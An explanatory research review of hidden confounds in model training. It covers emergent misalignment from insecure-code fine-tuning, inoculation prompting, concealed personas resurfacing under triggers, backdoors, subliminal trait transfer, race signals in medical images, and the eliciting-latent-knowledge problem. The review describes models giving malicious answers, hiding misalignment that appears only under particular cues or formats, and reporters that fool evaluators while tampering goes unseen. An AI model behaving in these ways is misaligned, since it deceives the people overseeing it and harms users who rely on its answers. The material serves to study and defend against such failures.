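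A judge using SHIFT might find nothing to switch off even when the model relies on a confound. The confound might lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, or its effect might be too small to make the list of features. One feature might combine the confound with the intended signal, so that the judge keeps both. The judge might also see the confound but think it relevant, or be unable to recognise it, as could happen with patterns in medical images that experts cannot see.

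## Unplanned side effects of fine-tuning in language models

In nearly all of these searches, the experimenters already knew which confound was present. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, has produced one that surprised the researchers who found it. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

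The word "confound" has a slightly broader meaning here, covering not just properties of the input but also a trait that the training answers share, such as apparent ill will. The model learns this trait along with the skill its developers want to teach.

### The same code with a different request

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original datasets. The main one contains 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't request and the assistant doesn't mention. After training, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, none about code. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

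The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found a rate of 20% on the eight questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They had picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a typical question.

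The side effect also depends on the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates as about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for its GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model. Their own replication on the Qwen model found 6.6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found the effect in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't tell from the data alone whether the side effect will appear.

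Betley's group also built two control datasets. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests so that users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The second control works as an intervention because it keeps the code the same and changes the apparent intent behind it, so insecure code alone can't explain the misbehaviour. But someone had to see the misbehaviour and suspect that intent was the reason before building that dataset, so the experiment identified the confound only after a model had learnt it.

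Later results make the contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they placed the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. Nadaf found no contrast in the answers of a model with 14 billion parameters. Training on insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and training on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. A small difference in the expected direction did appear in the first step of training.

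Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) offer a causal account in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Whoever assembled the data wanted code with hidden flaws, and that intent produced both the task (writing vulnerable code) and a persona (someone concealing the flaws). The curator's intent is a confounder because it is a common cause of both, and the persona is the spurious variable. They read the educational control as a change in the curator's intent. However, the two datasets contain identical answers, so the persona can't be a property of the answers alone. The model must infer it from the request and the answer together, which would make it hard to spot by reading the code.

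### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that leaves the training answers unchanged. Developers train the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school maths problems so that every one was in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each example, the model learnt to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learnt Spanish but not capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

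Both traits appear in every answer, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The developer uses a one-sentence instruction, which names the confound, to determine which trait the model keeps.

The inoculation sentence for emergent misalignment was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learnt the narrow behaviour each dataset taught. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. One dataset contained insecure code, another showed models cheating on their tasks, and the third consisted of harmless but unpopular tastes in music and art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Few people would have thought to inoculate the third dataset against misalignment.

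The instruction can be fairly general, but it has to describe the trait. On insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant's code often has subtle errors worked as a fix for misalignment, while a nearly identical placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues needed less knowledge to defend against a *backdoor*, a hidden phrase that switches bad behaviour on. They only had to tell the model that it behaved unusually when a prompt contained an unusual token, without specifying the token or the behaviour. A prompt that mentioned unusual behaviour but no trigger was much less effective. So the developers could be vague about the confound, as long as they knew that it depended on a trigger.

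Inoculation often hides a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that led it to give its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in a particular format. Adding the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. Restoring the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and in some runs even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back.

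Diluting the bad data has the same weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training examples and ordinary helpful chat made up the rest, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When answers were requested as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned. A tester who didn't know that the bad examples involved code would have had little reason to try that format.

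Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce this leakage by setting aside a few examples that are free of the trait (5% of the data in their main experiments), repeating them under varied ordinary prompts, and inoculating the rest. This works better than inoculating everything, but leakage rises substantially if examples that show the trait slip into the clean set. A person or program therefore has to recognise the trait to sort the examples.

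### Training on the trait, or removing its direction

A prompt can't inoculate against something the model refuses or is unable to do. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train while the original weights stay fixed. They train a first adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model. With it attached, they train a second adapter on the real task, then discard the first.

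In one test, every training answer was in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn the French but not the cipher, which it couldn't produce on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, while models trained with the adapters learnt some French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine set-ups, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, although the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

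Here a dataset of examples specifies the unwanted trait. To protect against misalignment, for example, Riché and colleagues had a language model rewrite 5,000 ordinary conversations so that the answers were badly misaligned. The examples can cover a different subject from the task. They also don't need a description of the trait, so in principle the method could work for a trait that people recognise but can't put into words, as long as someone has noticed it.

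*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the model's activations. Researchers find directions in the activations, either with sparse autoencoders or by looking for the directions of greatest variation. A person interprets them and marks those that represent the unwanted concept. The researchers project these directions out during training so the model can't use them, then switch the projection off at the end. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that, on insecure code, the better of the two versions cut misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from about 4% to 0.5%. As in SHIFT, someone names the unwanted concept when interpreting the directions, which can happen after a first look at the model.

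Knowing the direction doesn't guarantee that removing it will help:

- Nadaf projected a "persona" subspace out of a model's activations throughout training on harmful advice, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn, though this partly follows from how the experiment measured that skill.
- *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking selected internal features suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but that it returned with longer training as the model found a way around the block.
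- Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions didn't increase it. They think the training process overcompensated.

Stopping training early changes nothing in the data or the model's activations, but choosing when to stop still requires knowing which side effect to look for. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually mastered the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, they could stop before any significant misalignment and keep at least 90% of the skill. They chose the stopping point by testing each saved version for misalignment and comparing it with a model trained on secure code. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had no such test. Similarly, an engineer who hasn't thought of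 backgrounds can't use worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for Just Train Twice.

### A method that finds the direction without a label

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues claim that their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), needs no label for the confound. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with a LoRA adapter.
2. At each place where the adapter changes the model, take the leading singular direction of the change.
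3. Discard the adapter and fine-tune again from the start, removing that direction from the gradient at every step.

The second step relies on a standard way of splitting up a matrix. The change in one layer's weights, ΔW, is a table of numbers that can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v), writes one pattern to its output (u), and has a strength (σ). GRASP keeps u₁ and v₁, the patterns in the strongest term. In the third step, it replaces the gradient g by

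g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

where ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ is the amount of g that lies along the direction. The model keeps whatever it had already learnt along this direction in pretraining, but fine-tuning can't easily add to it. This differs from concept ablation, which takes the direction away entirely while the model trains.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat each example's gradient as the sum of a spurious part and a task part. They prove that, under three assumptions, the leading direction is close to the spurious one.

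1. **The confound is coherent.** Its part of the gradient points the same way in every example, along u_S v_Sᵀ, and only its size varies. Its average size is ᾱ.
2. **The task is complex.** The average task gradient, μ, spreads about equally over r different directions, as when insecure code covers many kinds of vulnerability. Individual examples also add noise of size at most τ.
3. **The link is surprising.** ᾱ is much larger than both the size of μ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that a pretrained model doesn't expect the trait to accompany the task, so learning the link takes a large change.

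The identification bound is then

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 when the direction is exactly right. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the middle term doesn't. Suppose N is large enough to ignore the noise, and the task gradient has size 1 and spreads over 25 directions. If the confound's size is 5, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 5), or 0.92. If its size is 0.4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

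The test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with insecure code. In the table, "task" is how often the model writes vulnerable code when it should. This rate was 39.9% before fine-tuning. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Misaligned | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions of greatest variation | A person interprets them | 0.5% | 84.8% |
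| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | A person interprets them | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, 2 passes | Answers labelled as misaligned or aligned | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | Leading singular direction | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. It did better than the same projection using a direction found from labelled answers. But the test consisted of 800 answers to the eight standard questions and included none of the cues that exposed hidden misalignment in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

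The other two results are more modest. On bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment in a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 20 to 4 of 800 answers. The model followed the style of its training data as closely as before.

The third dataset consisted of financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose less than half as much, to 0.397. The quality of the financial advice was also higher with GRASP, at 0.99 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the quality lost in ordinary fine-tuning.

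Nadaf also found that removing a persona subspace from the gradient made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned against 26.7%). This doesn't contradict GRASP, because that subspace came from the original model's activations, not from the weight change. The result suggests that the choice of direction matters a great deal.

### When the confound is not surprising

GRASP is another counterexample to the strict claim. It assumes that confounds cause large, uniform changes in the weights, rather than requiring someone to name or list the spurious variables or mark environments. Its information about what is surprising comes from pretraining.

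Many familiar confounds would fail this test. A language model already learns in pretraining that nurses are usually women, so fine-tuning it on biographies in which every nurse is a woman would produce only a small gradient for that link, and GRASP could miss it. The first few steps of fine-tuning may add little to the existing bias, but small updates repeated over thousands of examples can still strengthen it, and GRASP is designed to leave alone whatever the model learnt in pretraining.

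Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that in such cases the bound becomes vacuous and the method "correctly does not identify" a factor. That is true of the theorem, but the algorithm always finds a leading direction, because every nonzero matrix has one. In the example with 25 task directions, each has a strength of 0.2. If the confound's strength were 0.1, the leading direction would probably belong to the task, and GRASP would remove part of the skill and leave the confound in place.

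They recommend checking that the first singular value is much larger than the second. On average, it was 2.3 times as large on the medical data and 2.8 times as large on the political data. A gap like this shows that one direction dominates, but that could also happen if the task itself were simple.

### Who decides that the direction is unwanted

When a model is fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, every example has both traits, and a model given a problem in English would be unlikely to produce either. Both traits therefore look like spurious factors under GRASP's assumptions. GRASP would presumably remove whichever one changed the weights more, whether the developer wanted to keep the Spanish or the capitals. Inoculation prompting handles both cases because the developer specifies which trait to drop.

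Environment inference and GRASP have the same limitation, since the confound is taken to be whatever an ordinary model relies on in the first case and whatever ordinary fine-tuning changes most in the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation by advising users to inspect the leading directions and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't show how a user would do that. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the adapter changes the weights in 448 places, each with its own pair of long lists of numbers. It might be more practical to train the model with and without the projection and compare its answers, but the user would still have to ask questions that bring out the difference. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues knew to ask about misalignment and politics, and they chose datasets on which they expected their assumptions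 to hold. A developer who measured only coding would have seen 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 92.3% for GRASP, and might well have shipped the misaligned model.

### Traits that leave no visible sign in the data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data seems to show no sign of what the model will learn, whereas a careful reader of the insecure code could have noticed that the answers looked like the work of someone hiding flaws. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, then have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those responses. The student often acquires the trait.

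*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher's instruction is "You love owls." The student never receives that instruction and trains only on numbers, yet it names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. Human readers and language models acting as judges find at most a slight trace of the trait in the training data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the original work also passed traits through code and written reasoning, and finds a similar effect in models that process images.

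This rules out remedies that depend on reading the data. No one can label the examples by trait, pick out the clean ones, or write a rule that matches the suspicious ones, as UNMASK requires. Even a person who knows that the teacher loves owls can't point to the numbers that carry the preference. Inoculation might still work, since it needs the trait's name, not its location in the data, and Tan and colleagues report early signs that it does. GRASP might too, because it examines the weights instead of the text, but the GRASP paper includes no test on such data.

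The trait is easy to describe once the student displays it, so someone who happened to ask the student about animals could discover it. The experimenters knew what to ask because they had chosen the trait. A developer who trains one model on another's output lacks that knowledge, and the teacher may have traits that its own developers have never noticed.

Knowing where training data came from may help more than reading the data. Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, so developers could weaken it by choosing a teacher from a different family, even if they didn't know which trait they were blocking. They would need a record of which model wrote each example. The protection would also be incomplete, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites later work in which traits passed between different models when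 the requests covered a broad range of subjects.

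## Medical imaging models that use information experts cannot see

Neural networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists widely believe that X-rays don't show it. Nobody planted this hidden signal, whereas in subliminal learning researchers give the teacher model its trait themselves. Race has a name and appears in patient records, but nobody has managed to describe what it looks like in the image.

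### Recognising race in nine collections of images

Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models made different errors for different racial groups even when given only the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) asked whether the models might be recognising race. The researchers defined race as a social category, not a biological one, and used patients' self-reported race.

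The study used nine image collections, including three of chest X-rays with more than 220,000 images each. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The table shows the results for Black patients.

| Images | New patients, same collection | Patients from another collection |
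|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

Accuracy on chest X-rays barely fell in other hospitals, so the networks can't have relied mainly on a feature specific to one hospital, like the metal token the pneumonia detector relied on. The claim that experts can't do the same is less secure, because it rests on what radiologists generally believe, and none of the experiments listed in the paper tested radiologists.

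### Ruling out explanations one by one

Gichoya and colleagues then tested factors that might explain how the networks predicted race. They checked how well some of these factors predicted race without the image. They removed others or held them fixed, and checked whether the networks could still predict race.

| Possible explanation | Race predicted from the factor alone | Race predicted from images with the factor removed or fixed |
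|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | 0.61 or less | 0.94 (patients with no finding) |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | – |
| Bone density | – | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

The right-hand column is the stronger evidence. An X-ray may show a patient's build or illness in more detail than the records do, so a factor that predicts race poorly in the records can still help a network predict it from the image. The bone test is imperfect because clipping the brightest pixels may have left some bone visible.

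Another result fits less well, because the AUC was only 0.75 when the researchers trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed. They don't discuss this figure in the main text. Balancing the data may have lowered the AUC by leaving fewer images to learn from, but disease could also explain more than the other tests suggest.

Damaging the images didn't reveal the signal either. One filter removed broad shapes and left only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, yet networks trained on such pictures still recognised race well. Another filter removed fine detail, and performance held until the blurring was severe. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. The networks did better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels.

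Cropping the images did not locate the information either, since in most cases the models did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. They concluded that they could not isolate any image feature responsible for the result. The information seems to occur in many places, so removing it from one leaves it in the others.

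### Present, encoded and relied on

These experiments show that information about race is *present* in the images. A diagnostic model might still fail to *encode* it, meaning that the information is lost before the final layer. A model that encodes race may not *rely* on it for its diagnosis, and race is a confound that the model has learnt only if the model relies on it.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same work, tested whether a network trained to detect disease had also encoded race. The researchers froze everything in the network except the final layer, then trained a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, which they took as a sign that the network had implicitly learnt to recognise race.

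*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows why this test can't establish that a model relies on race for its diagnosis. Suppose the frozen part of a network produces two independent numbers, a and b, that follow the same bell curve. The network diagnoses disease from a + b, while a − b indicates race. A new layer could read race perfectly from a − b. But the diagnosis would contain no information about race, because a + b is independent of a − b, just as overall brightness was independent of colour balance in the light tunnel.

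They repeated the test with four frozen networks. The AUC for recognising Black patients in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, was:

- 0.78 for a network trained to detect disease in all patients
- 0.79 for one trained to detect disease in White patients only
- 0.78 for one trained on ordinary photographs
- 0.67 for one with random weights and no training at all

The network trained on photographs was not trained on any X-rays, so it can't have learnt to recognise race from them. Its features were rich enough for a new layer to extract race. Passing this test is therefore necessary for reliance on race but far from sufficient, and it doesn't even show that training to detect disease taught the network anything about race.

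To test whether the model relied on race, Glocker and colleagues compared its errors between groups. They set its threshold so that it wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of all patients who had one. For Black patients the rate was 23%. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was, so they resampled the test set to even out these differences. The rate for Black patients then fell to 20%, the same as for White patients.

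A gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. Reliance on race, past misdiagnoses in the training labels, or the small number of Black patients could each cause such a gap. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

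Changing the correlation gives more direct evidence. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, studied networks that diagnose narrowed leg arteries from photoacoustic images of the calf, which are made using light and sound. In one training set, every patient with the disease was male and every healthy person was female. The resulting model's AUC was 0.21 lower on a test set balanced by sex than on one with the same imbalance as its training data. A model trained on balanced data performed consistently on both.

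So a diagnostic model can come to rely on a patient's sex when the correlation is extreme. The study is small, with 147 people and 48 in each training set, and its confidence intervals are wide. The result may also not carry over to race in chest X-rays. EMJ's *AI Model Bias in Diagnostic Medical Imaging* describes a 2024 comparison of chest X-ray models, which found that the models best at predicting race also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Reliance on race would produce this pattern, but another difference between the models could explain both their ability to predict race and their accuracy gaps.

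### How much known factors explain

Networks may predict race indirectly, through ordinary factors that differ between the groups in a dataset. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) tested this on heart ultrasound videos, 433,469 from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and 99,909 from Stanford. Networks predicted sex well from a standard view of the heart, with an AUC of 0.84 at Cedars-Sinai, but race only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.60. A simple model given only the patients' other illnesses reached 0.62.

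The researchers then varied how strongly race correlated with sex or age. When the sexes were matched, the AUC for telling White from non-White patients was 0.57. When nearly all White patients in the data were male and nearly all others female, it approached 0.84, the network's AUC for recognising sex. The test videos must have had the same imbalance, since a network that recognised only sex would predict race no better than chance on balanced videos. Across these experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how the researchers composed the data.

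This shows that confounding can produce almost any apparent ability to recognise race, but not that it produced the results on chest X-rays. The signal in heart ultrasound was weak from the start, and Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their findings to other kinds of image. On chest X-rays, age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

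Models may also recognize race from the way staff take an X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work, which found that recording settings, such as the view, are major contributors to race recognition. Staff often use a different view for patients who are too ill to stand, for example, so the view can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to anatomy.

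Sutariya and Petersen kept only frontal views and one image per patient, and trained a diagnostic model on randomly rotated and flipped images. A new final layer on that model predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64, well below the 0.86 in *Reading Race*. Using only frontal views can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in several other ways, including the racial groups and the test set. The lower figure also reflects what a diagnostic model encodes, and a network trained directly to recognise race might do much better on the same images.

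Sutariya and Petersen report that Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could identify race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions. This narrows down the form of the signal, but not whether the body or the machine produces it.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks predicting race from heart MRI responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image and fell when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. With enough work, people may therefore be able to partly describe a feature that they can't describe today, but these researchers were already looking for race.

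### What the remedies can do with a label and no description

Group robust training needs each patient's race and diagnosis, which can both come from the hospital's records. Resampling a dataset to balance the groups uses the same information, as does a method described in the EMJ article that forces a model to discard demographic information during training. None of these methods requires anyone to find a visible trace of race in the image, though they still face their usual difficulties.

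Editing an image is much harder than editing text. A counterfactual pair would need the X-ray that the same patient would have had if they were of another race. Nobody knows which pixels to change, and because race is a social category, it isn't clear what this counterfactual means. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) edited text instead, taking published cases and creating eight versions of each by changing the race and sex stated in the medical history. For models that also receive the images, this leaves any trace of race or sex in the image unchanged.

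Cruder edits have limited effects. Sutariya and Petersen tried blacking out everything except the area around the lungs, cropping to a box around the lungs, and adjusting the contrast. On patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, none of these edits made much difference to how well the model's features predicted race. The table gives the results on patients from another hospital, with the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups in the last column.

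| Change to the image | Race AUC | Diagnosis AUC | Gap in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Black out all but the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Crop to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Adjust the contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they mainly measured how much information about race the model encoded. Blacking out the image removed the most information about race and left the gap in diagnosis unchanged. Adjusting the contrast removed none, and the gap was slightly smaller. These differences are small, but they give no reason to think that encoding less information about race makes a model fairer.

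Newer tools for finding shortcuts in medical models also depend on the label. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combine more than 20 detection methods in one program. It takes the model's features E, the diagnosis Y and a sensitive attribute A, such as race, and treats the following as a sign of a shortcut:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

A positive result means that the features encode race, in the sense that they still carry information about it once the diagnosis is known. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. The detection methods also disagree. Of the 13 benchmarked, three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, three or four detected race in models applied to CheXpert, and only two did in models applied to a second dataset.

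### A confound with neither a label nor a visible trace

Suppose a drug slightly changes the texture of lung tissue in a way no radiologist can see. Doctors give it mainly to patients they already suspect of having pneumonia, and the dataset doesn't record who took it. A model trained to detect pneumonia could learn to detect the drug. It would then do well on patients whose doctors already suspected pneumonia but badly on the others, who need the model most.

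Nobody could group patients by drug use or compare the model's errors between the groups. Cropping the images to the lungs would keep the signal, and a heatmap that highlighted the lungs would look reassuring. If a sparse autoencoder isolated the texture as a feature, a person inspecting that feature would see only lungs.

Methods that infer the groups might still work if the first model relied on the drug and enough patients broke the pattern. Labels for each image's hospital could also help if hospitals prescribed the drug differently. Testing the model at a hospital that didn't use the drug would show a drop in accuracy, but not the reason for it. If every hospital followed the same prescribing guideline, the model would pass all these checks until the guideline changed.

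If chest X-rays are marked by hospital, an invariance constraint might reject race without anyone having thought of it, because the link between race and disease differs between hospitals. In the figures from Glocker and colleagues, pleural effusion appears in 41% of scans of White patients and 33% of scans of Black patients in CheXpert, compared with 27% and 16% in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital. But effusion is also much more common overall in CheXpert (41% against 25%), so the same signs of fluid may imply a different probability of disease in each hospital. The constraint could then penalise the intended features too.

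### Why the known cases don't show how common the problem is

One convincing case is enough to prove that models can extract information that people can't locate in an image, but not to show how often this happens. Studies of this kind can only test for features that someone recorded. Researchers could test for race, age and sex because hospital records list them. Glocker and colleagues cite similar work that predicted smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, which also required records of both.

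Confounds found in other ways tend to make sense to people afterwards. Cajas and colleagues mention models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes COVID-19 models that had learnt which institution an image came from.

Studies of accuracy across racial groups don't show whether a model relies on information its makers can't see, either. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 27 studies, several of which reported differences between groups, but such differences can arise without any shortcut. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 671 AI-enabled devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, but none of this work shows how many of them rely on such information.

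The race labels could still help test methods meant for unanticipated confounds. Researchers could strengthen the link between race and a disease in the training data, hide the labels from the people running the method, and check afterwards whether the method had reduced the model's reliance on race. Unlike tests on backgrounds and hair colour, this would measure performance on a feature that experts cannot describe.

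## Tests that imitate tasks beyond human ability

Because hospitals recorded patients' race, researchers can hide those labels from a method and use them afterwards to score it. Some tasks are too hard for people to label. If a model wrote security plans too complicated for any engineer to follow, nobody could label them as safe or unsafe, or pick out the ones that only look safe, so people would lack labels for both the intended feature and the confound. To study this situation, researchers take a task whose answers they know, hide the answers from the training method, and use them only to score the result.

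### A diamond that people can see only on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A neural network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions by the building's machinery. People's ratings determine which predicted videos count as good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best one. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

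To predict that video correctly, the network must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the network's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter whose answers match what the network represents.

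People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers perfectly. The *direct translator* translates the diamond's location from the network's internal model into human terms. The *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video. The diamond's actual location is the intended feature, and a person's belief about it is the confound.

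Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a version in which an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs, all accurately. A truthful reporter and a simulator, which predicts the engineer's labels, then both score 100% in training. Now suppose 40 out of 100 harder programs contain a fault the engineer can't see. The truthful reporter labels all 100 accurately, while the simulator gets only 60 right. But if the engineer marks the answers, the simulator scores 100% and the truthful reporter 60%.

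Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. If the engineer had mislabelled 20 of the first 1,000 programs in a predictable way, the simulator would still fit every label while the truthful reporter would fit only 98%, so training would favour the simulator.

This confound is easy to describe, unlike the unnoticed writing habit in the reward model's data, but it is hard to label. Group DRO would need examples where the truth and human belief differ, each labelled with the truth, and people would label those examples wrongly.

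Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. The operator knows what happened, so the training data can include correct answers to questions that an observer would get wrong. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then make errors in training. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would answer the training questions correctly and could still miss tampering too sophisticated for any human to understand.

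Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers change when the network's internal state changes. This is meant to count against a reporter that relies only on what a person can see. However, a reporter could earn the reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick among the possibilities that fit the video.

### Why correct answers may not be enough

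Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. Both concern *robustly capable* models, which do as well as possible under every training distribution. In the first, the training method does not favor any of these models over the others, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Such a method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest model. In the second, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict. Every robustly capable model then simulates the evaluator.

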